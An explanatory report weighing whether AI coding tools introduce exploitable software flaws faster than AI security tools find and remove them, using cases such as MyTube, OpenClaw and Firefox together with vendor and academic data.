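# Whether AI-written code introduces vulnerabilities faster than AI security tools remove them

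## How security flaws enter and leave software

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that an attacker could use to do something the software should not allow, such as reading another customer's records or running programs on someone else's machine. Almost every large program contains some. Programmers add flaws when they write and change code and remove them when they repair or delete it, and AI tools now take part in both. Coding tools built on language models write a large share of new software. Other tools, often built on the same models, search software for flaws and suggest repairs. Whether these tools together leave software with more flaws or fewer depends on how fast each kind works and on what one counts.

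### Warnings, flaws and attacks

Much of the search for flaws is automatic. Static analysis searches source code for suspicious patterns without running it. Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs to see which make it fail. Language models can now also read code and run tools to test a suspicion. All of these methods produce findings, which are possible flaws that nobody has confirmed yet. The suspicious line may be harmless, or a check elsewhere in the program may stop the attack.

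Not every real mistake can be exploited. A flaw is exploitable if an attacker can reach it and use it in the software as people run it, and it is exploited once somebody has done so. For example, Anthropic's May 2026 report *ANT-2026-0JJXMV3G · supabase/auth* describes a flaw that Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's own models, found in the login component of Supabase, a platform for building web applications. A logged-in user could add a new passkey (a credential that sits on a phone or hardware key and replaces the password) without proving their identity again. The model identified the flaw from the source code alone, and nobody had yet reproduced the attack on a running system. An attacker would first need to steal the victim's session token, but the passkey they added would keep working after the victim changed the password. Supabase's maintainers released a patch within three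 weeks, so they presumably agreed that something was wrong. The patch doesn't show how many sites an attacker could have used the flaw against, and the report's only severity rating, "medium", is the model's own.

The counts for these stages can differ widely. In early 2026 SecurityScorecard, a company that sells security ratings, scanned the internet for OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI assistant run on users' own computers. According to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*, the company found 28,663 internet addresses with a publicly accessible OpenClaw control panel. It judged that attackers could take complete control of 12,812 instances, and it matched 549 to earlier data breaches, which does not prove that anyone had broken in through OpenClaw. The article's headline uses a different figure, over 40,000.

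Public statistics on software flaws mostly count catalogue entries. A CVE is a uniquely numbered entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. A CWE is a standard category of software weakness, such as SQL injection or a missing authorization check. A security advisory is a published notice that names a flaw, the affected versions and usually the fix. The number of new CVEs per year has grown for a long time, but it counts only disclosed flaws. Flaws that nobody has found have no CVE, and flaws in the private code of a bank or a hospital usually don't have one either.

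### The path of one flaw

CVE-2026-33890 is a flaw in MyTube, a program that people install on their own servers to download and play videos from YouTube and similar sites. Most of the flaw's history is public.

A flaw enters a project with a commit, a saved change to the project's code. MyTube, for example, kept a list of web addresses that visitors could call without logging in. The list had to include the address for logging in with a passkey, but it also included the address for registering a new one. Because MyTube gave administrator rights to anyone who logged in with a registered passkey, a stranger could register one, log in with it and control the whole installation.

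Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public list of disclosed flaws that its compilers trace to AI-written code, attributes this flaw to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. The researchers' software starts from the fix, finds the earlier commit that last touched the faulty lines, checks that commit for the signatures that AI tools leave, and has a language model judge whether the commit caused the flaw. The researchers warn that this process can go wrong at more than one step. The attribution here is firmer than most because the program's pseudonymous developer, franklioxygen, advertised it as "100% Prompt-Engineered. 0 Lines of Manual Code." on the *MyTube* project's front page as it stood on 30 January 2026.

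The date of the faulty commit is less certain. OSV's *CVE-2026-33890* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists the introducing commit as unknown and so counts every earlier version as affected. The January front page already offered passkey login, so if the mistake came in with that feature, attackers could have exploited it for at least eight weeks before the CVE appeared. Commits reached users quickly. A June 2026 copy of releasealert.dev's *franklioxygen/MyTube* shows 335 releases, about one every 13 hours.

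MITRE's official record of the flaw, *MyTube has an Unauthenticated Admin Privilege Escalation via Passkey Registration* (2026), lists the means of discovery as unknown, so the find can't be credited to either a person or an AI tool. GitHub, the code-hosting company, reserved a CVE number on 24 March 2026 and published the entry on 27 March, listing version 1.8.71 as the fix. The short patch, reproduced in SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-33890*, removes the registration address from the public list and adds a check that the person registering a passkey is an administrator. NVD's *CVE-2026-33890 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, classifies the flaw as CWE-284, improper access control, and includes GitHub's severity score of 8.9 out of 10.

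OSV's *CVE-2026-23837* (2026) describes an earlier flaw, from January, in the same access-control component. A visitor could skip the login check by sending no login cookie. The developer fixed that flaw in version 1.7.66, and either overlooked the passkey mistake at the time or added it afterwards.

A high severity score does not mean that anyone has attacked the flaw. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, noted in MITRE's record that the MyTube flaw had a proof of concept (a demonstration that the attack works), but did not mark it as under active attack. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-33890* (2026) lists a score of 0.0049 under EPSS, a standard scheme for estimating the chance of an attack, which means a chance of about half of one per cent within the next thirty days. Security people call a flaw a zero-day if somebody attacks it before a fix exists and an n-day if somebody attacks it after it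 becomes public. MyTube's flaw could still become an n-day on any server running the old version.

Such servers may exist for a long time. The recommended way to install MyTube is as a Docker image, a packaged copy that each operator downloads and starts. A running copy stays at its old version until the operator downloads the new image and restarts. Nobody has published a count of how many MyTube operators have done this.

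OpenClaw's control panel accepted an address from a link without checking it and, when it opened, sent the user's stored login token to that address, so one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the machine. The maintainer released the fix on 30 January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). Four days later, the security company Hunt.io's *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) reported more than 17,500 vulnerable instances reachable from the internet. HEAL Security, citing SecurityScorecard's data, reported that 78% of exposed instances were still running older versions. Hunt.io and SecurityScorecard both sell protection against this kind of exposure, but their scans probably understate it in one respect. Internet scans cannot detect copies that accept connections only from the user's own computer.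 The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* explains that the attack worked on those copies too, because the user's browser makes the connection.

The order of the steps can vary. Anthropic dates the Supabase discovery to 10 May 2026, the message to the maintainers to 15 May, the patch to 4 June and the public report to 18 August. Users therefore had ten weeks to install the fix before attackers could read a description of the flaw, while OpenClaw's users had a few days. However, a skilled reader can often guess a flaw from an open-source patch.

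### Inflow, outflow and stock

Inflow is the number of exploitable flaws that enter production software (software in real use, as opposed to prototypes) in a given period. Outflow is the number that leave it in the same period, through installed fixes or removal of the code. Stock is the number of flaws present at a given time, including undiscovered ones.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country's software holds 1,000 exploitable flaws on 1 January, and that programmers and coding tools add 300 during the year. Searchers report 900 findings, of which 500 are real mistakes, and 400 of those are exploitable. Maintainers write patches for 300 of the exploitable flaws, and users install 200 of those patches by 31 December. Another 50 flaws disappear because owners delete or replace the code around them, usually without knowing that a flaw was there. The year ends with 1,000 + 300 − 200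 − 50 = 1,050 exploitable flaws.

If the searchers report 1,800 findings and nothing else changes, the stock at the end of the year is still 1,050, because a finding removes nothing until somebody installs a fix. The extra findings might even do harm for a while, if they bury the urgent ones or if attackers read the published advisories faster than users update. In *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, Faghani (2026) models this process for a single organisation, with separate terms for introduction, discovery, the queue of known flaws and repair. He also points out that older models of flaw discovery assumed a fixed pool of flaws that searching gradually empties. That assumption suits a finished program but not one with a new release every 13 hours, because the releases keep adding flaws.

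The illustration treats a flaw as either present or removed, but real flaws are removed gradually, as individual copies are patched. The OpenClaw flaw was a single mistake with one CVE, but it affected many thousands of machines. Anyone tracking advisories would have marked it as resolved, even though 78% of the exposed copies still lacked the fix.

### How AI came to work on both sides

In 2021, GitHub previewed Copilot, an AI tool that completed the line or function a programmer was typing. The programmer still decided whether to accept each suggestion. Coding agents, which spread from 2025, took over whole tasks. *VibeGuard* (2026), a paper that proposes an automatic security check for AI-generated code, describes developers who also hand over build scripts, packaging rules and deployment settings, and who respond to an error by pasting it back to the AI without tracing its cause. The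 paper also cites the head of Claude Code, who said in late 2025 that the tool had written all of his own contributions to it. He was speaking about his employer's product, but the developer of MyTube made much the same claim about that project.

Fuzzing and static analysis, two methods of finding flaws, are decades older than language models. In 2023, Google began using language models to write the small driver programs that a fuzzer needs to reach a piece of code. Since then, companies have built tools that search whole projects, review proposed changes before a project accepts them, and write patches. Anthropic's report to Supabase included a suggested fix. According to depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), the company's AI system audited OpenClaw's code and reported a critical flaw, which a human researcher then combined with another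 he had found himself to build the one-click attack. The company sells the system, so it had an interest in publicizing the find, but the maintainer's advisory and patch confirm that the flaw was real.

AI may well have both introduced and removed security flaws in OpenClaw. Hanqing Zhao of the Georgia Tech group told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that the program appears to be heavily vibe-coded, meaning that AI writes nearly all the code and the person reads little of it. OpenClaw had more than 300 security advisories by then. Most traces of AI authorship were gone, and Zhao's group could confidently tie only about 20 cases to AI.

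### The question

This report covers all software in production use, including open-source packages, commercial products, the internal systems of companies and governments, and small self-hosted programs like MyTube. It excludes prototypes that never leave their author's laptop. It considers all exploitable flaws, whether or not anyone has catalogued them. A total gives a serious flaw in a hospital system the same weight as a minor one in a video player, so severity and the number of users also matter. The period runs from early 2025, when coding agents began to spread, to the autumn of 2026.

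The right baseline is harder to determine, because code that people write by hand also contains flaws. If a programmer would have built the same feature without AI and made the same number of mistakes, AI has not increased the number of flaws. But many AI-written programs would not exist otherwise. MyTube might be one, and if so, its users would have had no such program without it, or would have used another video downloader with flaws of its own. Similarly, fuzzers and human researchers would eventually have found some of the flaws that AI tools find, and for those the only benefit of the AI tools is earlier discovery.

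The question is therefore whether AI has added more exploitable flaws to production software than it has removed, with both counted relative to what people would have added and removed without it. The invented country above, with a second column that is also invented, shows why this differs from asking whether the stock of flaws is growing.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stock on 1 January | 1,000 | 1,000 |
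| Flaws that enter | 300 | 260 |
| Flaws that leave | 250 | 190 |
| Stock on 31 December | 1,050 | 1,070 |

The stock of flaws grows in both columns, but it ends the year 20 lower with AI than without it. If people without AI would have removed 230 flaws instead of 190, the stock without AI would have ended the year at 1,030, and AI would have raised it by 20. The "With AI" column is the same in both cases. Scans, advisories and repair records can at best provide the figures for that column, and the figures for the other have to come from estimates of how people would have worked without the tools.

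## The case that AI coding adds flaws faster than they are removed

People who hold this view mostly accept that AI tools find real flaws and help to repair them, but they think coding tools add flaws faster, because a model can write code at almost any speed while people have to check and repair it. Chris Wysopal of Veracode, a company that sells software security testing, states this conclusion in the title of *Why AI coding is widening the software security gap* (2026). Veracode's essay *AI, Application Security, and the Illusion of Control* argues that people have always written insecure code, but "AI turns insecurity into a throughput problem." Hanqing Zhao, who founded Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar, told Infosecurity Magazine, "More AI code means more AI-introduced vulnerabilities" (*Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*).

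Combining what the various holders say gives an argument with five premises:

1. The volume of code that reaches production is rising sharply.
2. The flaw density of that code (the number of flaws per thousand lines) is not falling enough to compensate.
3. Reviewers trust fluent code and read less of it.
4. Shared models repeat the same mistake across unrelated projects, so an attacker who discovers it once can use it many times.
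5. Repair depends on people, and their number is not growing to match.

All five claims are empirical, so measurements could show any of them to be false. The argument could hold without the claim about repeated mistakes, because the number of flaws could rise even if every one were unique. That claim mainly concerns how useful each flaw is to attackers.

### Why volume alone could be enough

AI coding could add flaws faster than they are removed even if AI writes code no worse than people do. In TechRadar's *AI coding is putting software risk on steroids*, Veracode's chief information security officer blames the speed at which organisations can now build and deploy AI-generated code, and denies that the code is "uniquely flawed". The security consultancy SRLabs likewise writes in *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*: "The problem is not that AI makes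 code worse."

The number of flaws that enter production is the amount of new code multiplied by its flaw density. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company ships 100,000 new lines a year with one exploitable flaw per thousand lines, and repairs 90 flaws a year. It adds 100 flaws, so it ends the year with 10 more than it had at the start. Then it adopts AI tools that write code with half the flaw density, and ships 300,000 lines a year. If it still repairs 90 flaws, it now adds 150 and ends the year with 60 more, even though the AI's code has fewer flaws per line. To keep adding only 100 flaws a year, the company would need the density to fall to a third of its original value. With ten times as much code, the example in Veracode's essay, the density would have to fall to a tenth.

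The volume of code appears to have risen sharply. OpenAI's Codex opened more than 400,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) on GitHub within two months of its release, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). Zhao put Claude Code's share of public commits on GitHub at over 4% in early 2026, and his Radar attributed 35 of the CVEs disclosed that March to AI tools, up from six in January. But not all pull requests are accepted, and the volume premise would fail if most of the extra code never reached users or if it mainly replaced older code with just as many flaws.

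People who hold this view rely heavily on laboratory tests for their claim about flaw density, such as Veracode's finding that models introduce a known flaw in 45% of coding tasks. But a failure rate on test tasks does not measure the flaw density of the code that organisations ship. Supporting the claim would require comparing that density before and after organisations adopted the tools, and such data is harder to get. If density had fallen in proportion to the growth in code, the argument that more code means more flaws would fail.

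Veracode's 2026 survey of 1.6 million applications gives more direct evidence about real software. According to The News International's *AI is creating more security problems than it solves, report warns*, 82% of companies carry "security debt", meaning known flaws left open for more than a year, up from 74% the year before. This is weaker evidence against AI than the headline suggests. Because a flaw has to be at least a year old to count, much of the debt probably dates from before coding agents were common. Veracode also attributes 66% of the most dangerous long-lived flaws to third-party code, which a company's own programmers did not write, with or without AI. Better scanners also find more flaws in the same code, which could explain part of the increase.

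But another vendor, the security testing company Synack, found that the total number of vulnerabilities across its customers stayed roughly stable in 2025, though high-severity ones rose by 10%, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). The stable total is evidence against a large increase in new flaws at those companies, at least in the first year of coding agents.

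### How closely people read the code

Veracode's essay describes a "comprehension gap" in which developers under deadline pressure accept working code they don't fully understand, and lose practice at spotting mistakes because "the machine is doing the drafting and the human is doing the approving." Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that even careful teams "aren't going to catch everything when half the codebase is machine-generated."

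It is less clear that trust is the cause. In a survey by Sonar, another company that sells code-checking tools, 96% of developers said they did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. Many developers therefore sometimes skip the check on code they don't fully trust, presumably for lack of time. There is also some evidence of misplaced trust. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a controlled study in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe it was secure. However, these participants were judging code they had written with the tool, which differs from reviewing a colleague's code.

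*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects. Of the 12,975 that received a recorded review, AI agents alone reviewed 7,625 (59%), people alone reviewed 1,316, and people and agents together reviewed 4,034. Some of the human comments were instructions to the agent rather than judgements of the code. These figures probably understate human attention, since a maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting.

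When people do review AI-generated code, they may work harder than they do on human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. The extra rounds could mean closer scrutiny or more mistakes to send back. A direct test would plant the same flaws in changes from people and from agents and count how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers caught as many in both under normal workloads, the premise about inattentive review would be wrong.

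### Shared models and repeated mistakes

If AI agents do most of the recorded reviewing, it matters whether they miss the same things that the writing model got wrong. Ghanem formalises this worry with a result from the older literature on software reliability. The chance that a flaw gets past review is

P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t),

where *b* is the chance that the writer makes a mistake on a given task, *t* is the chance that the reviewer would miss it, E is the average over all tasks, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the writer and the reviewer struggle with the same tasks. For example, suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. The writer never makes a mistake on the easy ones and makes one on 20% of the hard ones, an average of 10%. The reviewer would miss 10% of mistakes on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones, an average of 30%. If the two were independent,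 3% of tasks would end with an undetected flaw. In fact 5% do, because the mistakes occur exactly where the reviewer is weakest.

People also tend to fail at the same tasks, since some tasks are hard for everyone. Ghanem suggests that sharing a model or training data makes this worse. He presents it as a hypothesis that AI systems fail together across writing, defending and testing software.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, tested part of the idea by repeating a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same missile-defence program. Five coding-agent systems, running 23 models between them, wrote the program in three languages. The researchers ran the 48 versions that passed the entry test on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been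 independent. Many of the shared failures were traced to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The failures were wrong answers rather than security flaws, but they show that using a different model doesn't guarantee different mistakes. The human programs of 1986 had also failed together, so the experiment doesn't show that models are more alike than people.

In Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, Zhao warns that an attacker who finds a faulty pattern in one AI-written project can search thousands of others for it. Security researchers made a similar argument in 2003, when they warned that a single flaw in a dominant operating system exposes everyone who runs it. AI-written projects can have the same flaw even if they share no code, as long as the models used to write them tend to produce the same faulty patterns.

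In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) tried to exploit those habits. They had six models write web applications, such as online shops and blogs, and ran two static-analysis scanners over the code. For each model, they built a table linking visible features, such as a login form or an upload button, to the warnings that tend to come with them. They then used the tables to predict the warnings in new applications from the features alone. The predictions included at least one actual warning for 69% of applications with one scanner and 73% with the other, compared with 10% and 20% for random lists of the same length.

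So an attacker could guess where to look without seeing the code. But the predictions were of scanner warnings, and a manual audit judged that 18% to 26% of the warnings did not reflect a genuine insecure pattern. With one of the scanners, using the wrong model's table reduced the share of warnings predicted by only about a quarter. Many of the habits therefore seem common to several models, and perhaps to web programming in general. The experiment included no applications written by people, and if those turned out to be equally predictable, the claim that AI has made the problem worse would be much weaker. Repetition can also help defenders. Kordonsky and colleagues suggest filters that activate when a model writes a login or payment feature, and a company that corrects a bad habit in its model improves all its customers' new code at once, though it doesn't fix the code they already have.

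### The people who verify and repair

SRLabs argues that security depends on a pipeline of checks that is "human-limited", because people must decide whether a reported flaw is real, whether an attacker can reach it and whether the proposed fix is right. AI makes both code and findings easier to produce, but SRLabs says that almost all AI output in its own audits still needs expert review. Rules about who may do what, such as who can approve a payment, are the hardest to check. A reviewer needs to know what rule was intended to tell whether the code enforces it, and when a model wrote the code, there may be nobody who can explain the intent.

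SRLabs illustrates this with a public mailing-list exchange from February 2026. Anthropic had reported that a Claude model found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software, and had described three of them. Joe Malcolm pointed out that none of the three seemed to have a CVE and that the fixes for two were not yet in any release. Eli Schwartz added that developers of OpenSC, a smart-card library, had discussed replacing a function partly because it kept triggering automated warnings. He read this as an attempt to stop the warnings rather than to make the software safer. The exchange shows how a finding can take up a maintainer's time without removing a flaw, though three examples can't show what happened to the other findings.

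*AI is uncovering software bugs faster than firms can patch them* (2026), by the credit-rating agency Moody's, reports repair times for more than 9,000 organisations that Moody's rates, using data from the cybersecurity analytics firm Bitsight. The median was 87 days for flaws that CISA lists as under known attack, 107 days for other flaws, and 59 days for flaws used in ransomware attacks. The average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first known exploitation fell from 745 days in 2020 to 44 in 2025, according to the security company Flashpoint. These figures aren't directly comparable with the repair times, because they are averages over flaws that attackers used, while the repair times are medians that include many flaws attackers ignored. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* describes an October 2026 follow-up that gives the same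 87 and 107 days. The follow-up uses data from February, so it isn't a second confirmation.

Moody's also describes how bad reports waste repair time. Before 2025, about 15% of the security reports sent to curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, led to a confirmed flaw. The share then fell to around 5%, so the maintainers went from reading about seven reports per real flaw to reading about twenty.

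However, most of the Moody's report is about flaws being found faster than they are fixed. Finding a flaw doesn't change how many exist, so the backlog of known flaws can grow even while the total number falls. Moody's does forecast that vibe coding will make new flaws more common, and supports this mainly with Veracode's 45% figure. It also expects AI tools to help developers catch mistakes as they write code.

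Some evidence also contradicts the premise about repair. Synack's customers cut their average repair time from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025, so a security team's output can grow even if its headcount does not. Infosecurity Magazine's *Enterprise Applications Carry 4.31x More Critical and High Vulnerabilities* describes a study by Sonatype, which sells tools for managing open-source components. Companies in the study were creating applications almost five times as fast as before and carried 4.31 times as many serious flaws, but the median age of their unresolved flaws had fallen by 59%. Sonatype interprets this to mean that companies are repairing flaws faster, though not fast enough.

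The median age of open flaws could also have fallen because new flaws are being added faster than old ones are repaired. If a company has 100 open flaws, all a year old, and adds 150 new ones this month without repairing anything, the median age drops from a year to less than a month. To refute the claim that flaws are added faster than they are removed, one would need to count repairs and show that they had risen as fast as new flaws. SRLabs says automatic patching could bring this about if it becomes reliable for narrow classes of flaw.

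### What the holders sell

Veracode sells scanning and an automated repair product, SRLabs sells audits, and Sonatype and Synack sell related services. All of them benefit when customers worry about insecure code, which is a reason to check their figures but doesn't make them wrong. People without a product to sell have reached similar conclusions. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), an academic study, tested coding agents on 200 realistic tasks in large existing projects. According to the researchers' conference slides, the agent best at producing working code did so on 57% of the tasks, but its code both worked and was secure on only 11.8%. In iTnews' *State of Security 2026*, Luke Bampton, who leads application security at Monash University and supports more than 40 development teams there, describes a widening gap between finding flaws and fixing them, though this is an informed impression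 rather than a count.

The academic test supports the claim that AI-written code is often insecure. The evidence that repair is falling behind comes mostly from vendors and describes the organisations they monitor or serve, which may not be typical. Veracode also has a commercial interest in automated repair. Its essay recommends automating as much repair as possible and says the company built Veracode Fix for that reason. But if such products work well, repair will depend much less on how many people are available to do it, and one premise of Veracode's argument will no longer hold.

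## The case that AI tools will remove flaws faster than AI coding adds them

The companies that build the models mostly think that the world's software is full of old mistakes nobody had the time or skill to find, and that AI tools can now remove these faster than coding agents add new ones. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, makes the boldest claim. In April 2026 it released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla wrote in its post about the fixes, *The zero-days are numbered*, that "the defects are finite" and that developers are becoming able to find them all.

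Proponents argue that most exploitable flaws are in old, human-written code. A code base that changes slowly has a limited number of them, and these keep getting cheaper to find. Defenders can search their code before release, when attackers can't see it, and they can get the best models first. They add that new code need not replace the removed flaws with new ones, because the model that writes it can also check it. AI can also rewrite old code in languages that rule out whole classes of flaw.

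Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell both coding models, which can introduce flaws, and tools that find them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a programme giving selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work, with up to $100 million of free use. After that, participants pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Mozilla doesn't sell these models, but Anthropic gave it early access to one.

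Some people who don't sell AI models agree with them. The security expert Bruce Schneier endorsed Mozilla's conclusion in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), provided that defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly. He also criticized Anthropic a few weeks later in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and complaining that the company withholds the details behind its figures. *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, an unsigned Bloomberg Opinion editorial, also finds cause for "guarded optimism" in the recent discoveries.

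### Old code and a finite number of flaws

Several of the flaws that AI tools have found are at least 15 years old. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video library FFmpeg. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists flaws that had been in Firefox for 15 and 20 years. These examples don't establish how old most flaws are, partly because Anthropic's researchers chose to search old, important software, where most flaws were bound to be old. But coding agents only began to spread in 2025, so most existing flaws plausibly predate them.

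Any program of fixed length contains a finite number of mistakes. For Mozilla's claim to matter, there must be few enough to find them all, and the search must be able to reach every kind of flaw. On the second condition, Mozilla argues that attackers have traditionally had the advantage because an attacker needs only one usable flaw and can spend months looking for it, while the defender has to find them all. As long as skilled people could find flaws that machines couldn't, an attacker who hired them could expect to find something the defender's automated tools had missed. Mozilla says it has found no category or complexity of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview can't. If so, a defender who runs the model first leaves the attacker's experts with much less to find.

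Mozilla also says it has seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and it doubts that future models will uncover entirely new kinds. What it has seen so far is weak evidence for that prediction, because the results couldn't include flaws that the current model can't find. Mozilla's better reason is that people designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about whether it is correct. It concedes in a footnote that AI could change this. If models write code that people can't follow, flaws may become more complex at least as fast as the tools get better at finding them. The argument therefore applies better to Firefox than to MyTube, whose developer claims to have written none of the code by hand.

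### Cheaper searches and earlier access

Carlini and colleagues ran their search on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 and got several dozen findings, or hundreds of dollars per finding. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. At these prices, people can afford to search obscure libraries that nobody would have paid a human expert to read.

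However, attackers can pay for the same searches. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working attacks, though the test setup lacked the browser's outer defences. Finding flaws cheaply therefore favours defenders only if they have some other advantage.

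Proponents argue that defenders have an advantage because they can look for flaws first. Google Project Zero (2024) made this argument after its AI tool Big Sleep found a flaw in the database software SQLite. If developers fix a flaw before release, there is "no scope for attackers to compete". Users don't have to install a patch either, because they never had the flaw. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* lists two structural advantages. Defenders can give AI agents direct access to their own code, and they can use frontier models before comparable abilities reach open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Google Cloud adds that defenders know what their systems are for, while attackers have to guess.

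Access to the source code gives defenders a real advantage when the code is private, as a bank's is, although attackers can also use AI to analyse compiled programs. The advantage is much smaller for open-source software, because attackers can read that code too, and a published fix shows them where to look. Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that researchers at Epoch AI gave the model GLM 5.3 the information public when certain Firefox versions came out. In the laboratory, the model combined several flaws to compromise six versions. Mozilla now plans to stagger some fixes, so that an attacker who works out one flaw from its patch gets fewer hints about the second flaw needed to complete the attack.

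Defenders' lead in models is temporary, and its value depends on how quickly they use it. The organisations in the Moody's data took a median of 107 days to repair a known flaw. If the lead lasts six months, that would leave about ten weeks to find the flaw and write the patch, and half of the repairs took longer. Better models will keep arriving, so defenders may get a new lead each time, but they would have to repeat the same steps before it ran out.

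### Models that check what they write

Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit flaws to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic didn't train the model specifically for either task. If they are right, a model that gets better at programming should also get better at reviewing code, so the tools that increase the volume of code could also be used to check it.

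Checking code automatically before release would answer the strongest part of the opposing argument, that the number of flaws grows with the amount of code even if AI writes as carefully as people do. If the company in the earlier example tripled its output at the same flaw density, it would write 300 flaws a year instead of 100. An automatic check that caught two thirds of them would bring the number released back to 100, and the company could run it on every change without tripling its staff. Mozilla intends to scan Firefox patches as they arrive. OpenAI concedes in *Codex Security now in research preview* that coding agents are making security review an increasingly critical bottleneck, and it offers its own models as the remedy.

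Ghanem hypothesizes that a model tends to miss the mistakes it is prone to make. But a model might well catch a mistake it had just made, because a writer has to get every line right, whereas a checker with tools can run the program and try to trigger a suspected flaw. Even so, a developer may skip the check, because it costs money and delays the release, and the users who would benefit can't see whether the developer ran it.

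### Rewriting old code

Developers can also remove flaws without finding them. Google's CodeMender is an AI agent that writes patches and rewrites existing code to eliminate whole classes of flaw (The Hacker News, 2025). For example, it added safety annotations to libwebp, an image library that attackers had exploited in 2023 to break into iPhones (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The annotations make the compiler insert checks that stop the program from reading or writing outside the memory set aside for it. Such mistakes may remain in the annotated code, but attackers can no longer use them to take control.

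A design change can have a similar effect. Some researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox (the barrier that confines a web page) by tampering with shared templates in the browser's privileged code. Mozilla froze the templates instead of patching each case. Its engineers later saw many attempts to escape this way fail in the logs of their AI searches.

Mozilla is more cautious about wholesale rewriting. It helped to develop Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, but says it can't halt other work to rewrite decades of C++, and that Rust only addresses certain classes of flaw. Ellis (2026), in *Dichotomies*, thinks AI could rewrite much of today's deployed software within 18 months but doubts that anyone could deploy the result that fast. Memory-safe languages also allow exceptions, because code that controls hardware has to handle raw memory somewhere, and Carlini and colleagues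 found a memory flaw in virtual-machine software written in one. A program rewritten by AI may also have new logic mistakes, such as a missing permission check like MyTube's, which is possible in any language.

### The long run and the period before it

Most of these companies are forecasting, and several expect things to get worse first. Carlini and colleagues expect defence to win in the long run but call the transition "fraught". In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) predicts that code will eventually be harder to exploit than ever, after "a critical window of risk". He runs Google Cloud's security products business, and his essay ends with a list of products for getting through that window. In its May 2026 update on *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic says that developers will ultimately build far more secure software, but that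 for now vulnerabilities are found quickly and patched slowly, which creates new risks. Google has already identified a zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI.

A rise in attacks this year would therefore be compatible with the forecast, and the forecast is not evidence that the number of flaws is falling now. None of these companies says when the dangerous period will end, which makes the long-run claim hard to refute. That claim is also about how hard software is to attack, and software can become harder to attack without having fewer flaws. For example, attackers usually have to combine several flaws to take over Firefox, so one more barrier can make many existing flaws useless to them.

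Carlini and colleagues support the forecast with the history of fuzzing. When the first large-scale fuzzers appeared, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws. Attackers did, but fuzzing is now a routine defence for open-source projects. This is a reasonable precedent for using AI to find flaws, but it doesn't cover the flaws that AI coding adds, because fuzzers never wrote any of the software they tested.

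### From "many found" to "fewer left"

Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws in every copy that users updated, but we can't tell from that count how many remain. If a program has *N* flaws and a search finds a share *p* of them, the search produces *pN* findings and leaves (1 − *p*)*N* behind. The browser could have had 300 flaws and now have 29, or it could have had 2,710 and now have 2,439. A surprisingly large number of findings is partly evidence that the program had more flaws to begin with than anyone had thought.

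Repeated searches can help estimate *p*. Suppose two independent searches each find 90 flaws, with 30 in common. The second search found a third of the flaws that the first found, so each probably finds about a third of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 270. Together they found 150, leaving about 120 undiscovered. The true number left is likely to be higher, because some flaws are hard for both searches to find. In Hindustan Times' *Minutes to break in, months to fix*, a security vendor claims that the findings from five identical AI scans of the same code match only a third of the time. The vendor sells a competing kind of scanner and doesn't explain how it measured this, but if the figure is roughly right, one scan is far from exhaustive.

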